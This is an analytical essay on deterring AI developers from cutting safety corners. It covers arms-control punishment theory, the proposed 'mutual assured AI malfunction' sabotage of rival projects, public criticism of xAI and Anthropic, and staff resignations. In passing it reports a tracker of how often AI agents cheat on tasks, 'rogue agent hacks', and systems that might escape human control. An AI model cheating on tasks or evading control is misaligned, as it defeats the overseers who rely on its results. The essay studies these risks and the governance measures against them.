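Punishing violators has been a problem in arms control for even longer. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later directed the government's arms control agency, argued that even a good chance of detection deters potential violators only if they fear that the consequences will outweigh their gains. In January 1961, he published an article on the problem titled "After Detection—What?"

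Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a violation. Restorative measures recreate the situation that would have existed without the agreement. A violator may think it has little to lose from them, since it gains if undetected and ends up roughly where it started if caught. Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off than it would have been without a treaty, for instance through a military build-up.

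By this standard, grim trigger is only restorative. Without an agreement, both developers in the payoff table race and get 1 a round. A developer that joins the agreement and immediately breaks it gets 5 once and then 1 a round, which leaves it 4 points better off than with no agreement. The threat can still deter a patient developer that values years of mutual restraint, but it won't deter one that signs to gain a head start.

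Iklé also doubted that governments would carry out punishments. An injured country might not want to endanger other policies that mattered more to it, and people around the world would soon forget the violation. He thought economic and political sanctions were unlikely to work without military ones. To deter violations, a country had to show that it would accept higher defence spending and the risk of a faster arms race, so the most severe punishment Iklé considered was also a form of racing.

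Roberts found that by 2001, governments had built many institutions for dealing with violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, prohibits members from selling certain industrially important chemicals to countries that refuse to join, much like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions played an important part in North Korean decisions during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But any success was temporary, since North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

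Finding countries willing to punish violators remained difficult. According to Roberts, Middle Eastern members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's. Allies also distrusted American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to convince them of its claims about Soviet chemical and biological weapons. Roberts adds that some governments may have found it easier to dispute the evidence than to impose a penalty. AI developers could likewise dispute an evaluator's report to avoid punishing another developer, especially if the offender were an important supplier or partner.

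### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a more forceful response. They expect states not to tolerate a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, or to build a system that might escape human control. A threatened state could sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and ultimately by attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

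A threat to attack, unlike a threat to race, does not require the punisher to build anything dangerous. A state would also have a reason to carry out the threat after a breach, because the attack could prevent the outcome it fears. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after the attack it feared has already happened.

The threat is credible only if the state making it would expect to gain more than it lost by attacking. Suppose a state would lose 100 points if a rival's project succeeded, and it thinks the project has a 30% chance of succeeding. An attack with a 50% chance of stopping the project would save the state 15 points on average. A cyberattack would be worthwhile if it set the state back 5 points, but a missile strike that set it back 40, because it might start a war, would not.

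This makes it important to judge the rival's progress accurately. If the state in the example thinks the project has only a 5% chance of success, even the cyberattack is not worth carrying out. By the time the danger is obvious, the rival may have copied its model to many places or be close to finishing. A state that overestimates the danger could attack a harmless project. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a company can make an important advance in its algorithms without building anything visible from outside.

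Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang address part of this problem by proposing inspections that would distinguish threatening projects from ordinary uses of AI. States could also gather information through espionage. But the information has to arrive early enough, and a state preparing to attack has an incentive to hide what it knows.

Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. The target can repair its systems, protect them better and move the work somewhere more secret. Repeated attacks could prevent a project from finishing, but each one gives the target a reason to retaliate and to work faster. A state that fears losing its data centres may try to use them as quickly as possible.

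Escalation is a more serious danger, since the countries with the most advanced AI projects also have nuclear weapons. To reduce this danger, the proposal recommends agreeing on a clear ladder of responses, beginning with limited sabotage, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. This reduces the harm from a strike but does not ensure that the other side will see it as limited. A supporter can argue that an unrestricted race to superintelligence is riskier still, but that argument depends on sabotage preventing the race, which no country has openly tested.

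### Where firms differ from states

A company that sabotaged a competitor would commit a crime, so only governments can use this threat. Companies have options that states lack. Barrett points out that when firms may legally cooperate, they can write a contract and ask a court to enforce it. They do not need a punishment that each would choose to carry out on its own.

If the law prohibits firms from cooperating, they cannot openly renegotiate either, and Barrett finds his assumption about collective bargaining less convincing in that case. Competition law could therefore make a threat to race more believable by preventing two AI developers from agreeing to forgive a breach. It could also stop them from arranging a catch-up penalty, which both must understand in advance.

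Barrett's agreements are limited by participation because a sovereign state can refuse to join a treaty. A government could solve this problem within its own country, where it can require companies to follow safety rules, but developers in other countries could still stay outside.

Companies may also have shorter horizons than countries. A country under a trade penalty will usually still exist when relations improve, but an AI company that lets a rival catch up could lose its investors and never recover its position. If the company sees only a 60% chance of competing in another round, its discount factor d is at most 0.6, which is too low for a one-round catch-up penalty to deter a breach.

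Countries trade in so many goods that they can usually find something to withhold from one another. AI developers may buy little from their direct competitors, but they all depend on customers, skilled employees and suppliers of computing power, who can punish a developer without building a faster model.

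## Public criticism of xAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026

A developer that wants customers, employees or investors to turn against a careless rival can start by telling them what the rival did. Public criticism is a targeted penalty, but it doesn't hurt the offender until someone who hears it acts differently.

### How criticism could hurt a company

Public criticism could cause customers to leave. Suppose a developer with sales of $20 billion a year gains $500 million in extra sales by skipping a month of testing. If criticism drives away 1% of its business for a year, it loses $200 million and still comes out ahead. It would have to lose more than 2.5% to end up worse off. Business customers may care more than others because they have to answer for the tools they install, but switching is also more work for them.

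Investors could pay less for the company's shares if they expect lawsuits, lost customers or new rules. This matters most when the company is about to sell shares, because it then raises less money for the same stake. Recruits could choose another employer, and higher pay may not change their minds.

Lawmakers could respond to carelessness with stricter rules, but a developer can evidently also lose political support by talking about the dangers of AI. Before its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

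Journalists carry accusations to people who would never read a safety researcher's posts, and they can embarrass a company into disclosing more. The *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so only after media reports exposed clauses that restricted what people could say about the company.

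### Grok 4 without a safety report

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, a report describing a model's abilities, limits and dangers. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that xAI had not publicly joined several companies' July 2023 commitment to the White House to publish such reports for their most powerful new models. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had agreed to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses, and to be transparent about its risk assessments.

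Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and a break from the practice of other major developers. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. He also pointed to behaviour that xAI had not documented, such as Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

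Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported a similar complaint from Boaz Barak of OpenAI. He acknowledged that he worked at a competitor but said that competition was not the point. He noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek all published safety information about their models. He added that even DeepSeek's R1 has safeguards that users at least sometimes have to get around, though doing so is easy. He also criticised Grok's new "companion mode", which he thought would amplify emotional dependence on chatbots.

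Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who was advising xAI at the time, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Marks and Hendrycks could both have been right, since a company can run tests without publishing them. Outsiders could not judge how good the tests were. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed.

xAI moved faster on faults that anyone could see. It apologised after an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Grok 4 then searched for its own surname, found "MechaHitler" in an internet meme and repeated it. xAI changed the model's standing instructions to prevent this and to stop it from looking up Musk's views, and published the details. Embarrassing screenshots probably prompted these fixes more than the two researchers' posts did.

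The missing document, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, is dated August 20, 2025, about six weeks after the model's release. It includes results from tests of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The criticism may have helped, but xAI also had reason to write the card because it had said at the end of July that it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI and Google had also released models before publishing their system cards, so a late card was not unusual.

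Six weeks was a long delay for a safeguard, because if the tests had revealed a serious danger, users would already have had access to the model. Public criticism was an easy penalty to impose, since a post takes almost no effort, and xAI could end it by publishing the card. But the criticism did not take away the benefit of releasing early, and there is no sign that it hurt xAI more than the early release had helped.

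### A statement on the eve of a share offering

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories write that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge readers to reject its attempt to gain power, supposedly for everyone's good.

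The word "quietly" is hard to defend, because Anthropic had published its changed pause commitments and its reasons for them. The accusation about racing is more serious. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's charge that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.

Constantin names the Center for AI Safety as the organiser. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also write that the center led the effort, in its newsletter article *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), instead describes it as joining a coalition. The difference is small, but readers need to know who started an accusation to judge it.

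The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants superintelligence research to stop, signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate AI. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal also signed. Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed.

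A group this broad is harder to dismiss as a faction, but its members may not agree on a remedy. People who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to stop can agree that one company should not dominate without agreeing on what that company should do instead. The statement contains no condition that Anthropic could meet to end the criticism. xAI could publish a system card to answer its critics, but Anthropic would have to guess whether its critics wanted a pause, a different bill or less talk about safety.

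None of the people named on the website lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta as an employer. Many are professors, whose jobs do not depend on Anthropic. A safety organisation that relied on the company for money or access to its models would have had more reason to stay silent, even if it agreed, and could still benefit if others' criticism worked. Because of this second-order free riding, the number of signatures is a poor estimate of how many people agreed.

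Anthropic defended itself publicly that autumn in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. In September, after a departing researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives, Anthropic had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That claim could be true and still not answer the signatories, because a company can be more careful than its rivals without being safe.

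### What the offering can and cannot reveal

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The initial valuation was $1.5 trillion. The shares sold for $83, opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, about 17% above the offering price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By November 28, Anthropic's market value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, Nolan writes.

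Neither the record sum raised nor the later fall in the shares is good evidence of whether the criticism worked. Banks collect investors' orders for weeks before an offering, so many buyers had probably decided before November 18. They also already knew much of the signatories' case, since Anthropic's own prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors were also worried about an AI bubble, which could by itself explain the fall in the shares.

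Nobody knows how much Anthropic would have raised without the statement. If the criticism had lowered the offering price by 1%, the company would have received about $0.8 billion less for the same shares and still broken the record. That loss would be larger than what the hypothetical developer above gained by skipping a month of testing.

With a company whose shares already trade, researchers can estimate the effect of news by comparing the change in its share price with the change they would have expected from the market:

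unexplained change = actual change − (usual sensitivity × market change).

Accusations could cost a company billions of dollars in market value without a detectable effect on a single day's share price. If its shares usually move 1.5 times as much as an index of AI companies, they would be expected to fall 3% on a day when the index falls 2%. If they fell 4% on the day of an accusation, the unexplained 1% would be worth $15 billion for a company valued at $1.5 trillion. But if unexplained changes typically have a standard deviation of 3%, only a change of about 6%, or $90 billion, would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

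Anthropic's shares had no public price before November 19, so even this calculation can't be done for the statement. The banks' records might help if they show how investors changed their orders overnight. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, raised $75 billion in a share offering in June, but investors were also buying into its rocket and satellite businesses.

Hiring data could provide a better comparison. Suppose that the share of candidates who accept a job at Anthropic falls from 80% to 74% after the statement, while the share at OpenAI falls from 70% to 69%. If both shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the statement lowered Anthropic's share by five percentage points. However, candidates who turn down Anthropic may go to OpenAI, which would raise OpenAI's figure and make the effect look larger than it was. Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment in which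 they show the statement to a random half of a group of software buyers or job candidates and ask everyone which developer they would choose, although people do not always make the choices they report in surveys.

### Accusations from competitors

Rivals gain when customers lose confidence in a company, whether or not the company did anything wrong. This makes rivals willing to criticise, which helps with the first of the four tests, but it also makes their criticism less informative.

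Suppose that outsiders see a 30% chance that a company has cut corners. A disinterested critic would accuse it 90% of the time if it had and 10% of the time if it hadn't. After an accusation, the chance is

(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%.

A self-interested rival might accuse an innocent company 60% of the time. If so, its accusation would raise the probability that the company cut corners only from 30% to 39%, and most listeners would be right to do nothing.

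Barak anticipated this suspicion and said that his point was not about competition. His best protection was that anyone could see that xAI had published no system card, so people did not have to trust him. He and Marks also wrote as individual researchers, so their employers did not have to defend the criticism or explain their own late reports.

Excluding direct competitors from an accusation does not remove every conflict of interest. Hendrycks had advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, the year before he led the campaign against Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, who signed, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. These connections give a sceptical investor an excuse to ignore the charges, even if the charges are true.

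### Companies that promised more

Critics find it easier to show that a company broke its word than that its product is dangerous. In an essay published on the day of the offering, Soares argued that Anthropic does not act as its leaders' own warnings imply it should. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the pen name So8res (2026), he grants that the right course is uncertain for someone who thinks they can build superintelligence more safely than others, but insists that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice.

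This argument would not apply to a company that had never warned anybody. The signatories likewise say they singled out Anthropic because it is the only racing company that presents itself as a safety company. This gives companies a reason to avoid warnings and safety promises. Suppose a developer gains 2 points in trust and sales by making a safety promise, and would lose 10 points to criticism if it later broke the promise. The promise is worth making if the chance of breaking it is below 20%. If critics become twice as harsh, the loss rises to 20 points and the chance has to be below 10%. This deters some insincere promises, but also some honest ones from companies that are unsure whether they can keep them.

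A company can also weaken a safety promise without first breaking it. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments even as their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Fear of criticism may be one reason, but competition is probably a bigger one.

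The signatories can reasonably reply that if Anthropic used its reputation for safety to win investors, staff and political influence, then taking away an undeserved reputation takes away what it gained. This penalty is closer to the size of the offence than a general complaint about the industry would be, but only if the reputation is undeserved, which is difficult to judge from outside.

### Claims that people can check

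Public criticism can influence a developer when everyone can read the evidence. In October 2026, somebody leaked a draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and within days Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

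Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some measures the company wants passed. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the reply as a sign that Anthropic would fix particular clauses without understanding what was wrong with the whole. Even so, critics got a quicker response here than the Grok 4 posts or the November statement is known to have produced, though a draft bill is also far easier to change than a training schedule.

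Most accusations of corner-cutting concern things that happen inside a company. Outsiders can confirm that a system card is missing or that a policy has changed, but not that a team rushed its tests. Public measurements made the same way for every developer could let outsiders check more of these accusations.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices. Gray Swan, a security startup, tests the companies' models. In early December 2026 it launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose measures include how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

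| Developer | Institute's grade, July 2026 | Runs in which the agent cheated, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | Failing | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

xAI does badly on both measures, which makes the result harder to attribute to one organisation's opinion. It had fallen from fourth place to seventh in the institute's ranking, a year after the dispute over Grok 4. If that criticism persuaded xAI to publish one document, it did not lead to a lasting improvement in its standing.

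Anthropic drew the harshest public criticism in 2026, but it also had the best grade from the Future of Life Institute, whose founder, Max Tegmark, and president, Anthony Aguirre, both signed the statement against it. These facts are compatible because the company in first place may still be unsafe. The institute wrote in its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. Neither the grade nor the criticism settles whether Anthropic is racing toward self-improving AI, which is the main charge against it.

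Suppose criticism leads customers to move 100,000 tasks away from Claude Fable 5.2, and the models cheat as often as they did in Gray Swan's tests. Claude would have cheated on 4,100 of those tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on 800 and Grok 4.7 on 50,900. Rates in ordinary work could be quite different, but a boycott of one developer protects the public only if customers switch to a safer one. Without comparable measurements, they would not know which developer is safer.

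Rankings are a weaker basis for blame than grades or rates. If five developers have failure rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and every rate doubles, the danger doubles but the ranking stays the same. A developer that cares only about its rank could lower its standards along with its rivals and keep the same rank.

The institute's index is also slow. Scoring for the summer 2025 edition ended just before the release of Grok 4, and the next edition appeared in December. A developer that needed only a three-month lead would have gained it before its grade changed. The December edition left out four models, including Grok 4.1, that were released after its November 8 evidence cutoff.

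An index can also be unfair in what it counts. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it gave Chinese companies failing grades partly because it judged them by norms of self-governance and information-sharing that are less common in Chinese business, and that China already regulated advanced AI. On transparency, a careless company that publishes a great deal can outscore a careful but secretive one.

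Gray Swan's approach comes closer to what the public cares about, because it measures what a model does. But the large gap between Google's two models shows that a company's apparent record depends heavily on which model is tested. A developer could also improve its score by training its models on similar scenarios, without making them safer elsewhere. A high cheating rate does not prove that a developer cut corners, since it may have tried carefully to prevent cheating and failed.

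Unlike an open letter, test results give critics a number that the offender can change. If xAI brings Grok's cheating rate down from 51% to 5%, it can point to the new figure, and a critic who ignores it will lose credibility. Because the number can change, testers need to keep some scenarios secret and repeat the tests whenever a company releases a new model.

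## Staff who leave, refuse to join or threaten to go

Few people know how to train the most advanced AI models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the best researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. A company that pays a researcher that much presumably expects to lose even more if they leave.

A researcher who quits over corner-cutting penalizes the employer, which loses skill and time, without requiring anyone else to take more risk. Staff also learn of corner-cutting sooner than outsiders, because they may see a rushed test on the day it happens, while a rival may learn nothing until the model's release.

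Resignations still have to cost the developer more than it gained by cutting corners. The hypothetical developer in the previous section gained $500 million in sales by skipping a month of testing. If each researcher is worth $10 million more to the company than it pays them, 50 would have to leave to cancel that gain. A single resignation will rarely be enough unless colleagues follow or the public reacts.

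Once an employee has left, the company has no reason to doubt that they were willing to go, but repairing its safety work won't undo the loss unless they come back. A candidate who declines an offer gives up little if another developer pays about as well. The company can win over the next candidate by improving its safety work, but it may never learn why the first one declined.

Employees can also threaten to leave together, and they lose nothing if the company gives in. But it is hard to get enough people to join. Suppose each employee who leaves would forfeit $2 million in unvested shares (promised but not yet handed over) and could get $500,000 for moving to a rival. Nobody would leave alone. But if the shares lose value in proportion to the staff who go, anyone who expects more than 75% of colleagues to leave does better by leaving too. The same workforce may therefore do nothing or leave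 almost all at once, depending on what employees expect each other to do.

### OpenAI from 2020 to 2024

In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic after disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop AI safely. Anthropic is usually said to have seven founders, including Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own vision.

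There is no sign that OpenAI changed its safety practices in response at the time. Any effect came later, through competition. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible company. OpenAI later acknowledged parallels between its own safety framework and Anthropic's.

The threat of November 2023 worked much faster. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, accusing him of not being consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed too, although as a director he had voted to dismiss Altman.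 Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Microsoft's offer meant that the signatories did not risk unemployment. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because OpenAI had been planning a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees who wanted to defend a safety measure might have to put the value of their shares at risk to make the same threat.

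Whether staff used their power against restraint in 2023 is open to dispute. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. But the signatories complained that directors had told OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The board had the legal power to stop the company for the public's sake, but could not use it effectively if staff could carry on the same work at Microsoft.

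In May 2024, Sutskever resigned along with Jan Leike. The two had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The American Bazaar reports that Leike had disagreed with the leadership about core priorities "for quite some time". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by 2023.

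OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. It also created a board committee on safety, with Altman as a member. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, within weeks.

### Shares and silence

OpenAI made a clearer concession on its terms for departing staff. Days after Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company required people who left to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

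Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped it and released most former employees from their promises. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and it released the people who signed them.

Unvested shares discourage staff from leaving, and the threat of losing vested shares discourages them from speaking out afterwards. Suppose a researcher has $4 million in unvested shares and $6 million in vested ones. Quitting quietly costs $4 million. Publicly accusing the company as well costs another $60,000 if the accusation lowers the company's value by 1%. If a clause lets the company cancel vested shares, the accusation could instead cost the full $6 million.

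Some employers also use what Fortune (2025) describes as strict noncompete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor for a time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not enforce them, but British courts can, and Google DeepMind is based in London. A noncompete reduces the penalty for the employer because its rival has to wait for the new recruit, but it does not stop anyone from leaving the industry.

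Anthropic has worried about its employees' shares for a different reason. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's share offering would probably bring unprecedented wealth to more than 2,500 employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the company's job interviews reported that one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The question is a weak filter because candidates can easily give the expected answer, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

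The offering could also make staff more independent. Someone who has sold their shares no longer loses money when the company slows down or when a former colleague criticises it.

### Petitioning without leaving

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI developers published Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more than 1,300 by September.

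The signatories did not threaten to leave or ask any company to slow down at once. This made the statement easier to sign but gave employers little to fear. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and a company can comfortably support rules that would also bind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the statement was not simply a demand by workers against their managers.

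Meta's staff had more to argue about with their employer, because Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed the approach on the same day, although Meta's chief scientist had signed (Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026)).

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, these are 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of the respective workforces. Fortune puts Anthropic's staff at more than 2,500, less than half the LinkedIn number, which would make its share up to 22%. Either way, the signatories were far from the majority that made the 2023 threat so powerful, though they included many of the most senior researchers.

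Nate Soares criticised the statement for playing down the danger. Mowshowitz agreed that it was softer than he wanted, but thought its caution had persuaded people who disagreed about how soon a slowdown might be necessary to sign. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such common knowledge could matter if employees later threaten to leave, since each employee's decision depends on how many others they expect to join.

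Staff who stayed also influenced their employers' politics. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI said its policy positions depended mainly on how quickly its technology was advancing, and Curi's sources also cited a growing political backlash against AI.

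Scarce skills do not protect everyone who dissents. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe.

### A resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race because they expected competitors to behave worse (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

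Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. He therefore resigned in protest at the race and its likely consequences, and Anthropic had no specific breach to fix in response.

He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This made his warning harder to dismiss as self-interest, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also left the industry, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so no competitor gained a researcher.

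Several colleagues supported Coxon without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

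Coxon's post received more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about one million views. Sharma said his team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most" (Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026)). Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since public opposition to data centres had grown, and to attention attracting more attention. Employees therefore cannot know in advance how much a public resignation will hurt the company.

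Calls to slow down followed within days. Amodei published his plan and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would admit them too. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Coxon's influence was probably smaller than the order of events makes it look. The Hugging Face attack had led OpenAI to pause model training by the end of July, according to Axios. OpenAI then started training a much more powerful model on August 28. Anthropic had paused some of its own training by September 2 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary steps to slow down. The resignation gave executives a strong reason to respond in public, but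 there is little evidence that it slowed any model's training.

### What new hires tell the companies they reject

Amodei thinks hiring can spread safety practices without anyone resigning. He writes that many Anthropic recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers and journalists.

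Candidates who punish a developer by turning down its offer take the job they prefer, so they have little reason to leave the punishing to others. The developer also learns what to change, and can compete for the next candidate once it has changed.

But Amodei names neither the companies nor the practices, which makes his account hard to check. Candidates may also give a flattering reason when their new boss asks for one, even if they came mainly for the pay. And they can only reward the safety practices they can see, so a company might publish a safety policy to attract them and still rush its internal tests.

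Figures from Zeki and the venture capital firm SignalFire show that Anthropic does attract and keep researchers. Fortune reported Zeki's figures in a 2026 article on departures from Google DeepMind, and SignalFire's in 2025.

| Company | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Destination of people leaving DeepMind (Zeki) | Retention of recent hires (SignalFire) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 22 | 25% | 80% |
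| OpenAI | 5.7 | 14% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 | 21% | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Not applicable | 78% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. But a fast-growing company can have a high ratio of hires to departures even if its staff are no happier than staff elsewhere. If two companies each lose 50 people, and one hires 1,100 while the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 and 2.

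These figures don't show why people moved. Meta attracted almost as many of DeepMind's leavers as Anthropic did, although Zuckerberg had rejected the idea of pacing. Pay is an obvious alternative explanation. Amodei refused to match Meta's highest offers and said that employees stayed anyway (OODA Loop), which suggests that money was not their only motive, though they could also expect great wealth from their Anthropic shares.

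Individual moves are just as mixed. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its advertising strategy, according to Global News. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines that summer, citing her health, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). An outside survey that asked candidates for their reasons before they accepted an offer would provide better evidence.

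### When departures make things worse

Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers would refuse to approve a rushed test. If 10 of them resign and the company replaces them with more compliant people, only 10 are left to object. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality may be the first to leave, and that they take their criticism with them. The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team fits this pattern.

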